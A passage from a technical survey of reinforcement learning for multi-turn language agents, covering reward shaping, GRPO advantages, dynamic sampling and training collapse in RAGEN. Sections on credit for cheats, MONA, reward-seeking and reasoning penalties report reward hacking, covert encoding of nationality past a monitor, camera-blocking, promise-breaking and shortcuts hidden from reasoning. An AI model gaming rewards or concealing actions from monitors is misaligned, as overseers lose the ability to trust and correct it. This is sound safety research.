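Here $f$ is the share of turns with correctly formatted reasoning, and $v$ is 1 if the agent produced a valid output file. The other four terms are each 1 if the agent's predictions beat the corresponding threshold, named after a median score or a bronze, silver or gold medal. A correctly formatted episode that reaches bronze scores 0.7. Zhou and colleagues call the reward dense. It grades the result of an episode more finely, but the agent still gets only one number after the last turn, so it remains unclear how much each turn contributed.

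Partial credit can also change which policy is best. If the formatting is always correct, a policy that always reaches bronze scores 0.7. A policy that reaches gold half the time and otherwise produces no valid file averages 0.55, even though it wins more gold medals.

### Time-outs, crashes and wrong verdicts

Liu and colleagues, for Arctic-SWE, gave zero reward to episodes that ran out of turns. This teaches the agent to finish in time, but it also lowers the probability of good early actions in a run that needed two more turns. When a command ran past a 90-second limit, Zhou and colleagues instead left the whole trajectory out of the loss, so none of its actions became more or less probable.

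Leaving episodes out of training changes the objective. Suppose a policy chooses equally often between a slow method and a fast one. The slow method times out half the time and succeeds in 80% of the remaining episodes. The fast method never times out and succeeds in 60%. The slow method therefore succeeds 40% of the time overall, and an update that scores time-outs as zero favors the fast one. If training drops the time-outs, the mean return of the remaining episodes, used as the baseline, is 0.67. The slow method's remaining episodes average 0.8 and the fast method's average 0.6, so the update favors the slow method even though it succeeds less often.

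Excluding an episode is easier to justify when the surrounding software crashed. If a container fails or a file system returns errors through no fault of the agent, a reward of zero lowers the probability of actions that did not cause the failure. Upstage therefore logs a reason for every unsuccessful trajectory and excludes those it attributes to the environment collapsing. If more than half of the group remains, it duplicates valid runs to restore the original group size, and otherwise it discards the group.

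Duplicating a valid run to replace an excluded one can change the group's mean reward. If a crash had ended Run D in the February 29 example, one of the three remaining runs would have to appear twice. Copying Run A would raise the mean from 0.25 to 0.5, while copying Run B or C would leave it at 0.25. Exclusion also depends on diagnosing the crash correctly. An agent can crash its own environment by filling the disk or killing a process, and if this is logged as an infrastructure failure, the run is excluded and training does nothing to discourage the behavior.

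Scorers also make mistakes. Suppose that a scorer accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of failed episodes and rejects a fraction $\beta$ of successful ones, entirely at random. For an episode whose true return is $R$ (1 or 0), the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde R\mid\tau]=(1-\beta)R+\alpha(1-R)=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)R.$$

The constant $\alpha$ has no effect on the expected gradient, and the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$ rescales it. With 5% false acceptances and 15% false rejections, the expected gradient points in the correct direction but has 80% of its correct length. The policy still learns toward the same goal, but more slowly and with more noise.

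Errors that depend on the agent's behavior are more harmful. Suppose the hidden test for the date bug tries only February 29, 2024. A correct leap-year rule passes, and so does a line of code that accepts only that date. The scorer gives both a 1 every time, so more samples won't correct the mistake. If the policy is more likely to produce the one-date patch, training will reinforce it.

### Credit for preparing a cheat

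A scorer can judge the final result correctly and still not constrain how the agent reaches it. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), a theoretical paper, models training using reward frequency, or how often each action earns a reward in each situation. In a sandbox where an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed the task, the action that completes it has a reward frequency of 1 in every situation, including any in which the developer would have wanted the agent to stop and ask.

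The reward also applies to earlier actions. Run A had an advantage of 0.75, and a basic update uses that number for all five turns, including the one in which the agent only listed the project's files. If listing files doesn't affect success, this credit averages out over many episodes, because the same action also occurs in failed runs. But an early action that makes a later cheat possible increases the expected return, so its per-turn advantage $Q-V$ is positive, and better credit assignment would reinforce it more reliably.

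Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps are "jointly necessary but individually insufficient" for the high return. Their example of multi-step hacking is an agent that writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. It can write tests that are correct but so simple that almost any code will pass.

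In an invented example of how training encourages this, thorough and easy tests both earn a reward of 1 at the first turn because both are valid. At the second turn, the reward is the share of tests that the agent's code passes, which is 40% for thorough tests and 95% for easy ones. At first, the agent writes easy tests only 10% of the time.

| First action | Reward at turn 1 | Expected reward at turn 2 | Advantage from the full return | Advantage from turn 1 alone |
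|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 1 | 0.40 | −0.055 | 0 |
| Easy tests | 1 | 0.95 | +0.495 | 0 |

Training on the full return makes easy tests more common, even though the first turn, which writes them, gets no extra reward of its own. If that turn learns only from its own reward, training no longer favors easy tests.

Agents do use early turns this way outside toy examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol revealed information about a task's hidden tests by hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions. The evaluation doesn't trace this behavior to a particular training reward.

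### Shortening the horizon with MONA

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains each action only on a reward for that action, and an overseer supplies the foresight. In place of the reward-to-go $G_t$, the action at turn $t$ receives

$$r_t^{\text{MONA}}=r_t^I+r_t^A,$$

where $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_t^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. In policy-gradient form, the update becomes

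$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r_t^I+r_t^A-b_t\big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t).$$

This is like setting the discount factor to zero separately at every turn. Nota and Thomas showed that such updates need not follow the gradient of any single objective. MONA is designed not to maximize the return of the whole trajectory, so this is not a defect in the method.

The overseer must judge the action without seeing its consequences. If a person approves of the tests because they look thorough, the agent has a reason to write thorough tests. It again has a reason to write easy ones if approval depends on whether the later code passes. Using a causal model, Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent under ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none beyond the current step. A MONA agent can still have an incentive to mislead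 the overseer about the current action.

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In the test-writing environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests and then code, and another model judged the tests for correctness but not for coverage. Across ten training runs per method, ordinary reinforcement learning reached a higher measured return than MONA, but its programs did worse on separate high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" because it was already well trained on such problems and they wanted room for improvement. They acknowledge that this instruction may have affected what the model explored.

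The second environment concerned loan applications. The model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalized mentions of nationality. The task was built so that nationality always predicted the correct label, while the applicant's cash flow matched the label 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as an agent can without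 using nationality.

The monitor's penalty may not have taught the model to hide the information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, and it still encoded nationality covertly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of monitoring, though it is still good evidence that a later reward can shape an earlier message.

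The third environment is the grid puzzle. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block entering the hole, but an agent that obstructs the camera can push in both blocks and collect the reward twice. Each move reduces the reward by 0.01, so the second block makes up for as many as 100 extra moves. The researchers computed policies directly by value iteration, a method for small problems, and varied how many steps ahead the optimization looked. With a one-step horizon and good approval, the agent solved the task as intended, but with longer horizons it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all.

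That last result shows how MONA can make an agent less capable. The agent learns only plans whose steps look promising to the overseer, so it can miss a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues compare this with move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 and advised more monitoring instead.

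MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. At the second turn of the test-writing task, the agent could hard-code the expected outputs, and MONA would reward it. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to plan ahead internally even if its training is short-sighted. The approval also has to be independent of outcomes, which is a severe restriction in practice. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the covert use of nationality returned. Several popular methods for scoring individual turns rely on this kind of continuation.

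The evidence for long language-agent episodes is indirect, because both language-model environments have two steps and only the grid puzzle is longer. A coding agent with 60 turns would need an overseer able to recognize useful exploration at each turn, and the experiments don't show how accurate the overseer's approval would be.

### Do models learn to target the grader?

An agent can repeat a successful cheat without any concept of a grader. A more general possibility is reward-seeking, in which the model acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. The two can look identical in training, and both also look like genuine cooperation when the grader rewards the right behavior.

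Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated these possibilities by changing the model's beliefs. They generated articles, memos and other documents describing an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. They trained one copy of a model on those documents and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If $p_1$ is the rate of double quotes when the grader supposedly prefers them and $p_2$ is the rate when it prefers the opposite, the measure is

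$$\Delta=\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}-\log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}.$$

A positive value means the model favors the grader's preference. The logarithms keep the measure useful when one choice is already very common. Opposing preferences matter because a model told only about the grader might act as if users want the same thing.

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They tested three neutral coding styles and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. This required 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the preference for the grader over each of the other three authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoint. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

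Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed that tool to complete its task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise when the grader supposedly rewards completion | Breaks its promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint's rate of 87% was close to its rate before it saw any of the documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

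These results are relevant to multi-turn agents because the promise test is an agentic task, in which the model makes a commitment and later keeps or breaks it. The increase was less clear on ordinary agentic programming exercises, where some comparisons showed an increase and others were uncertain or slightly negative. The study also followed a single training run over time. It doesn't compare long episodes with short ones, or whole-episode rewards with rewards for individual turns, so it can't show which feature of the training produced the change.

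In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported a failed attempt to reproduce the pattern with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training therefore does not always produce the pattern seen in o3, but the two models and their training runs differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ.

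Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes an explanation for when reward-seeking spreads. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

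If a run has 100,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets at most 10,000 episodes of reinforcement. With 1,000 environments, it gets at most 100. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 100,000 in either case. *Physics of RL* makes a related argument with a toy model in which reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it was very rare at the start, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer it was, the more diversity it needs, and this threshold is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of diversity against initial frequency.

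The prediction doesn't imply that varied training must produce reward-seekers. Working out what the user wants also transfers between environments, and it may earn just as much reward when the scorers are accurate. Scorers that accept cheats would give reward-seeking an advantage. The prediction is about the variety of environments, not the number of turns, so it can't be used directly to estimate the effect of longer episodes.

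### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Subtracting a penalty for cheating can go wrong if the penalty also reaches the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which this happened by accident with a penalty for taking shortcuts. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in open discussion therefore overstated any fall in the shortcuts themselves.

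This can happen because of how the reward is calculated. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 on average and a shortcut earns 1, with a penalty of 0.5 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A shortcut that is mentioned then earns 0.5, less than honest work, but one that isn't mentioned still earns 1. Training can reduce the penalty either by making shortcuts rarer or by making the reasoning less informative, and in this example taking the shortcut without mentioning it earns the most.

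The Google incident links a change in what the model disclosed to a penalty on its reasoning, whereas reversing the monitor's reward in the loan experiment made no difference. The incident doesn't show that longer episodes make concealment more likely. But an agent writes reasoning at every turn, so such a penalty could act on many more passages in a long episode than in a single reply.

Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. For an agent that learns from whole trajectories, this policy removes only the direct pressure on its reasoning. The return also applies to the reasoning, so a penalty for a bad command lowers the probability of the reasoning before it, including reasoning that openly described the plan.

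## Group-relative advantages when the scored unit is a trajectory

Shao and colleagues designed GRPO for single replies, but the method doesn't depend on how the model produced its output. Zhou and colleagues note that the algorithm is the same for a one-turn reply and a trajectory of many turns. With an agent, each attempt takes more computation and each score covers more decisions.

### From a group of runs to an advantage

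The training code picks a task and sets up $G$ copies of its starting state, such as $G$ fresh containers with the same faulty program. The policy runs once in each copy, and the scorer gives each run a return $R_i$. The code then computes the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and converts each return into an advantage:

$$\mu=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2},\qquad \hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

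Finally, the code assigns $\hat A_i$ to every token the model wrote in run $i$, from the first word of reasoning to the last command. All runs need the same starting point because otherwise a high return might only mean that the task was easy.

In the February 29 example, the returns are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Run A gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=+1.73$, and each failed run gets $-0.25/0.433=-0.58$. Some software computes the standard deviation with $G-1$ instead of $G$, which gives 0.5 here and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

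Runs A and C share their first three turns, so the same outputs receive an advantage of +1.73 in one run and −0.58 in the other. These sum to +1.15, so their net effect is to raise the probability of those outputs.

When every return is 0 or 1 and $k$ of the $G$ runs succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each failure has $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A lone success among 16 runs gets +3.87, while each of the 15 failures gets −0.26. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the update depends only on the contrast between runs. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, express this in one equation:

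$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau_i)=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Here $\bar s_+$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)$ over the successful runs, and $\bar s_-$ is the average over the failed ones. The update moves the policy toward the successes and away from the failures. Its length is proportional to $\sigma$, which is largest, at 0.5, when half the runs succeed.

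### A run's own reward in the mean

The group mean includes the return of the run it serves as a baseline for, which violates the condition in the baseline proof. Leaving that run out solves the problem. The leave-one-out baseline for run $i$ is the average return of the other runs:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j.$$

Since the runs are independent, $b_i$ does not depend on what the model sampled in run $i$. The expected product of $b_i$ and the gradient of the run's log-probability is zero, so subtracting $b_i$ leaves the gradient estimate unbiased. For Run A, the other three rewards average 0, so its advantage is +1. For each failed run, the other three average one third, so its advantage is −0.33.

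These are exactly four thirds of the values that come from subtracting the group mean, 0.75 and −0.25. The ratio is the same for any returns, because $G\mu=R_i+(G-1)b_i$ and therefore

$$R_i-\mu=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i).$$

Including a run's own reward in the baseline thus multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction. In the two-turn example, where the correct derivative is 0.125, groups of two with a group-mean baseline give 0.0625 on average. A higher learning rate compensates for this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows the same equivalence between RLOO, which uses leave-one-out baselines, and Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

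The factor matters when group sizes differ. If crashes leave one task with two valid runs and another with eight, using the group mean as the baseline scales the first task's gradient by 0.5 and the second's by 0.875. A leave-one-out baseline weights them equally. Duplicating a valid run to refill the group, as Upstage does, breaks the baseline's independence from that run's return, because the baseline then includes the copy's identical return. Leaks between copies of the environment also break independence, for example when one run changes a shared database while another is reading it.

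Larger groups also make the baseline less noisy. If $v$ is the variance of the return on a task, the variance of $R_i-b_i$ is $v\,G/(G-1)$. This is $2v$ with two runs and about $1.14v$ with eight, so a better estimate of the mean is little reason to use more than eight.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The division changes what the policy learns. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard, because their rewards vary little and the divisor is small. They called this a question-level difficulty bias and proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which drops both the division and a length weight. They did not object to normalizing over the whole batch, a common practice in reinforcement learning, because it uses the same divisor for every question.

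Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out which objective the division corresponds to. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on one task. In a very large group with returns of 0 and 1, the mean is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The plain policy gradient for the task is $\nabla_\theta p$, so the normalized one is

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

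The equality follows from the chain rule, because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO therefore performs gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over tasks instead of the average success rate. Davis and Recht write about answers to questions, but their argument requires only that each sample be either right or wrong. It also applies to trajectories, since the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient.

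On a single task, the two objectives rise and fall together, but they can move in opposite directions when an update helps one task and hurts another. Suppose an update raises the success rate on a hard task from 5% to 6% and lowers it on a medium one from 50% to 48%. The average success rate falls by half a percentage point, but the arcsine objective rises because it gains 0.044 on the hard task and loses 0.040 on the medium one.

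The effect is much weaker with the small groups used in practice. The table gives the average weight on each task's $\nabla_\theta p$, calculated from Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups.

| Success rate on the task | Very large groups | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 10% or 90% | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 5% or 95% | 4.59 | 2.47 |
| 1% or 99% | 10.05 | 2.61 |

With eight runs, the weight never exceeds $\sqrt7$, or about 2.65, so the hardest task counts at most 1.43 times as much as one the policy solves half the time. With two or three runs, tasks are not reweighted, because every group with mixed results has the same standard deviation. The small constant that most software adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero also moves the objective back toward the plain success rate.

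Bay and Yearick measured the shift on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. In a simulation with groups of eight, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% received 14.3% of the total update without the division and 17.0% with it. In the limit of very large groups, the shares would be 13.9% and 24.7%.

It is less clear whether the extra weight helps. In the same simulation, the initially hardest quarter of the tasks reached a mean success rate of 99% with division by $\sigma$ and 88% without it. But each of the 6,000 simulated tasks had its own single parameter, so progress on one could not interfere with progress on another, whereas in a language model it can. Dividing by $\sigma$ also makes the steps at least twice as long, because $\sigma$ is at most 0.5. If both methods used the same learning rate, some of the difference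 in success rate is due to faster training. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain success rate, though they expect the best choice to depend on the problem. They also note that under all of these objectives, the optimum for a sufficiently flexible policy is to succeed on every task.

With graded rewards, dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences in return. Suppose that all four runs fail at a puzzle with a penalty of 0.1 per move, three with a return of −2.0 and one with −1.9 because it made one move fewer. The division gives the shorter run an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same advantages as in the February 29 group, where one run fixed the bug. Without the division, the advantages would be 0.075 and −0.025, in proportion to the small difference in return.

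### Groups without contrast

When every run in a group gets the same return, the group provides no learning signal about the task, and the advantage formula becomes 0/0 because the standard deviation is zero. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that implementations typically mask or skip such groups.

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ runs in a group succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The share of groups in which every run has the same outcome is therefore $p^G+(1-p)^G$.

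| Success rate on the task | $G=4$ | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 30% or 70% | 25% | 6% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 72% |

A real training set mixes all of these. On Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight have no contrast, as do 17% of groups of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, the recorded model either failed all 64 attempts or solved the problem every time. If a problem's success rate is exactly 0 or 1, no number of runs would produce a contrast. The share of groups without contrast falls during training as the policy begins to solve tasks it used to always fail, then rises again as it masters them. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, it rose toward 100%.

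Partial credit reduces the number of ties, because two failed runs can have different returns. But if the returns differ only trivially, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify those differences, as in the puzzle example.

### Dynamic sampling and its cost

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The system keeps drawing prompts and generating groups until it has a full batch of groups that contain both successes and failures, and discards the rest. Without dynamic sampling, the number of useful groups per batch shrinks during training and the gradient becomes noisier. Agent developers have adopted the same rule. For example, *Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trains a search agent that works with text and images only on complete groups with mixed results.

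*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that selectively discarding groups distorts individual advantages. On a task with a 10% success rate, groups of eight that contain both successes and failures have an average success rate of 17.6%, so a success looks less exceptional than it is. The paper proves that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the distortion.

Replacing groups whose rewards are all equal can leave the direction of the expected update unchanged. Suppose a task produces a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, with probability $q$. Its other groups contribute zero, so the average update from its mixed groups is the average over all its groups divided by $q$. If the system replaces each unmixed group with a new task drawn at random, the task appears in finished batches in proportion to $q$. The two factors cancel, and only the length of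 the expected update changes. If the system instead repeats the same task until it gets a mixed group, the factor $1/q$ remains. With groups of eight, a task with a 1% success rate then gets about 13 times its normal weight.

Dynamic sampling requires extra episodes. At a 10% success rate and $G=8$, the system has to generate on average 1.76 groups, or 14 episodes, for each group it can use. At 1%, it needs 104 episodes. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because a synchronous system spends most of its generation time waiting for the longest outputs anyway, and reports that dynamic sampling reached the same performance sooner. The argument holds for agents if idle GPUs and spare containers can run the extra episodes during the wait. It is weaker in systems that overlap generation and updates, where extra episodes compete with other work.

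The waste is more serious when environments are slow. Zhou and colleagues train agents on machine-learning problems, and a single execution of the agent's code averages nearly 200 seconds on the standard versions. If an episode contains ten executions, a group of eight episodes takes 4.4 hours of execution time. If 43% of groups are useless, each useful group takes an average of 7.8 hours. Zhou and colleagues cut the time per execution below 15 seconds by generating synthetic tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples, which would reduce the time per useful group to about 35 minutes.

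Results on whether dynamic sampling improves the final model are mixed. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that with groups of eight on reasoning tasks, accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the run with dynamic sampling did worse than the one without it. Dynamic sampling keeps or discards whole groups, which doesn't fit the paper's explanation that it can remove the correct responses from a group and leave only bad ones to compare, but the result may still be real. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that the method makes too little use of rare successes on hard prompts, and proposes amplifying their advantages. That would move the objective further from the average success rate, as dividing by the standard deviation already does.

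### Giving some tasks more runs

Another option is to vary the group size from task to task. Bay and Yearick derive how large a group must be for the normalized update to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its large-group value, which is roughly

$$G\geq\frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\,p(1-p)}.$$

Reaching 95% of that value requires exactly 11 runs at a success rate of 50% and 69 runs at 5%. The paper concludes that a uniform group size uses too many runs on tasks of medium difficulty and too few on very hard and very easy ones.

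This rule targets the arcsine objective. Without the division, the expected gradient points in the correct direction for any group of two or more, and extra runs only reduce noise. A developer with a fixed budget of episodes might reasonably do the opposite and concentrate on tasks of medium difficulty. Eight runs include both a success and a failure 99% of the time at a 50% success rate, but only 34% of the time at 5%. Bay and Yearick checked their formulas against recorded mathematics results and simulated tasks, but not by training a language model or an agent.

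If the system stops sampling as soon as a run succeeds, the group size depends on the outcomes, which changes the objective. Davis and Recht analyze a method that samples until it has a fixed number of correct answers and then trains only on those. It follows the gradient of $\log p$, where $p$ is the task's success rate. This gives each task weight $1/p$, so a task with a 5% success rate counts ten times as much as one with 50%. The system can avoid this by setting the group size before the runs begin, using success rates from earlier iterations. The leave-one-out baseline then remains valid, although the success-rate estimates go out of date as the policy improves.

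### RAGEN and the Echo Trap

All of these calculations assume stable training, but Wang and colleagues often saw training collapse in their RAGEN experiments of April 2025. Their framework, StarPO (State-Thinking-Actions-Reward Policy Optimization), scores whole trajectories and can use either the GRPO advantage above or PPO with a critic.

Three of their four environments are small artificial worlds, and the fourth is WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

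| Environment | Task | Reward | PPO against GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose one of two named options, in a single turn | 0.15 for certain from one; 1 with probability 0.25 from the other | PPO did better and collapsed later |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target; boxes can't be pulled back | +10 for finishing, +1 for a box on target, −1 for one off target, −0.1 per action | PPO did better and collapsed later |
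| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery grid with holes; a move goes as intended one time in three | 1 for reaching the goal | GRPO was more stable |
| WebShop | Find and buy a product that matches a request | Depends on the purchase | Both improved steadily |

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Instruct with 0.5 billion parameters for the first three environments and 3 billion for WebShop. Each iteration ran 16 episodes from each of eight starting states, for a total of 128 episodes of at most five turns and ten actions. Training lasted up to 200 iterations, or 100 for WebShop, and the team measured success on 256 fixed starting states per environment.

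Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic helped in Bandit and Sokoban by providing smoother reward estimates. In Frozen Lake, similar positions can lead to very different outcomes, which makes the critic's predictions hard to learn. They think WebShop needed less stabilizing because the models started out fairly good at it. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't test them separately.

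The collapse was visible in the model's outputs on the Bandit task, where the options had names such as Dragon and Phoenix. Before training, the model speculated in varied ways about what the names implied. By step 150, its outputs were nearly identical statements that it intended to choose Dragon, with no reason given. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a pattern of reasoning that once earned a reward, the model repeats it, and the repetitions fill the next batch. Dragon was the better option in this example, with an expected reward of 0.25 against 0.15, and repetitive reasoning is not necessarily a failure on a one-turn task with a single right answer. It is more worrying in Sokoban, where every puzzle requires a different plan.

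The spread of rewards within groups sometimes fell before the mean reward collapsed. In Frozen Lake with PPO, the standard deviation dropped sharply at step 40, when performance was close to its best, and the mean reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban with PPO, the two fell together near step 10. The size of the gradient spiked at step 90 in Frozen Lake, step 110 in Sokoban and step 170 in Bandit, and recovery after a spike was unlikely.

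The Bandit result is harder to read as a warning. With PPO, the spread reached its low point around step 70, before the mean reward peaked at step 120. That low point may mean that the policy had temporarily settled on the safe option, because always picking that option gives no spread, whereas always picking the better, riskier one gives a standard deviation of 0.43. A falling spread can also be a sign of success, because a group in which every run reaches the goal has no spread.

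### Training only on tasks with varied results

StarPO-S, the stabilized version, ranks the starting states in each batch by the standard deviation of their returns and trains only on the top fraction. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the data extended the stable phase from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. The default setting keeps 25%, or two of the eight starting states. The system still has to generate all 128 episodes, so filtering saves computation only in the updates.

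The filter is much stricter than dynamic sampling, which discards only groups whose returns are all equal. With 16 runs and returns of 0 and 1, a single success gives a variance of 0.059, while an even split gives 0.25. A filter that keeps two groups out of eight will usually drop the group with a single success, even though that success may be the first evidence of how to solve a hard task. This counteracts the division by the standard deviation, which gives such tasks extra weight. The filter also can't distinguish variation caused by the agent's choices from variation caused by luck. On a slippery lake, for example, 16 identical plans can produce both successes and failures.

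StarPO-S also uses a critic, removes the KL penalty and loosens the upper clipping limit. Compared with the basic version, it delayed collapse and reached higher success rates, with the smallest benefit on WebShop, where rewards already varied a good deal. Because StarPO-S makes several changes at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The runs that varied only the filter are better evidence of its effect.

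The final success rates were low, at 20.3% on Sokoban and 21.8% on Frozen Lake. Ordinary imitation training on 1,000 solutions from a search program reached 74.6% and 23%. This suggests that the main problem on Sokoban was probably that the small model rarely found good solutions to reinforce, which stabilizing the updates couldn't fix.

Wang and colleagues also held the batch size fixed and varied the number of runs per starting state, so more runs per state meant fewer states. On the training puzzle this made almost no difference, with success rates between 19.5% and 21.1%. On Frozen Lake, which the model hadn't trained on in this experiment, four runs per state gave 21.5%, 32 runs gave 18.0%, and one or two runs gave 12.5%. With 256 test cases, each rate has a standard error of 2 to 3 percentage points, so four runs probably are better than one or two, but the gap between four and 32 may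 be noise.

In Sokoban, the model's written reasoning shrank from 307 tokens per turn to 90 over 200 steps. A variant without explicit reasoning scored 20.7% on the training puzzle, about the same as the 21.5% with reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model had no incentive to keep reasoning, because a successful run earned the same reward whether its reasoning was muddled or sound.

### The 2026 follow-up

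A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a subtler failure that they call template collapse. The model's reasoning still varies from run to run, but it no longer depends on the task. Researchers often monitor training with entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, and entropy can stay high while this happens. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

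$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X).$$

The conditional entropy $H(Z\mid X)$ measures how much responses to the same input vary. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it falls toward zero in template collapse.

The researchers estimate it with a matching test. They compute the probability of each piece of reasoning under every input in the batch, then check whether the input that produced it gives the highest probability. If the reasoning has become a template, the test does no better than chance. Across training runs, the best version of the measure had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, so it is the better indicator but still a rough one.

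The researchers attribute the collapse to groups whose trajectories earn similar returns. As the spread of returns shrinks, so does the part of the gradient that comes from the task. Many training setups also include a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which act at full strength whatever the returns are, so these terms make up most of the update from a group with little spread. Gradient measurements support this. When the researchers sorted tasks into six classes by reward variance, the task gradient grew with variance while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. A group with identical returns can therefore still change the weights unless the code also excludes it from those terms.

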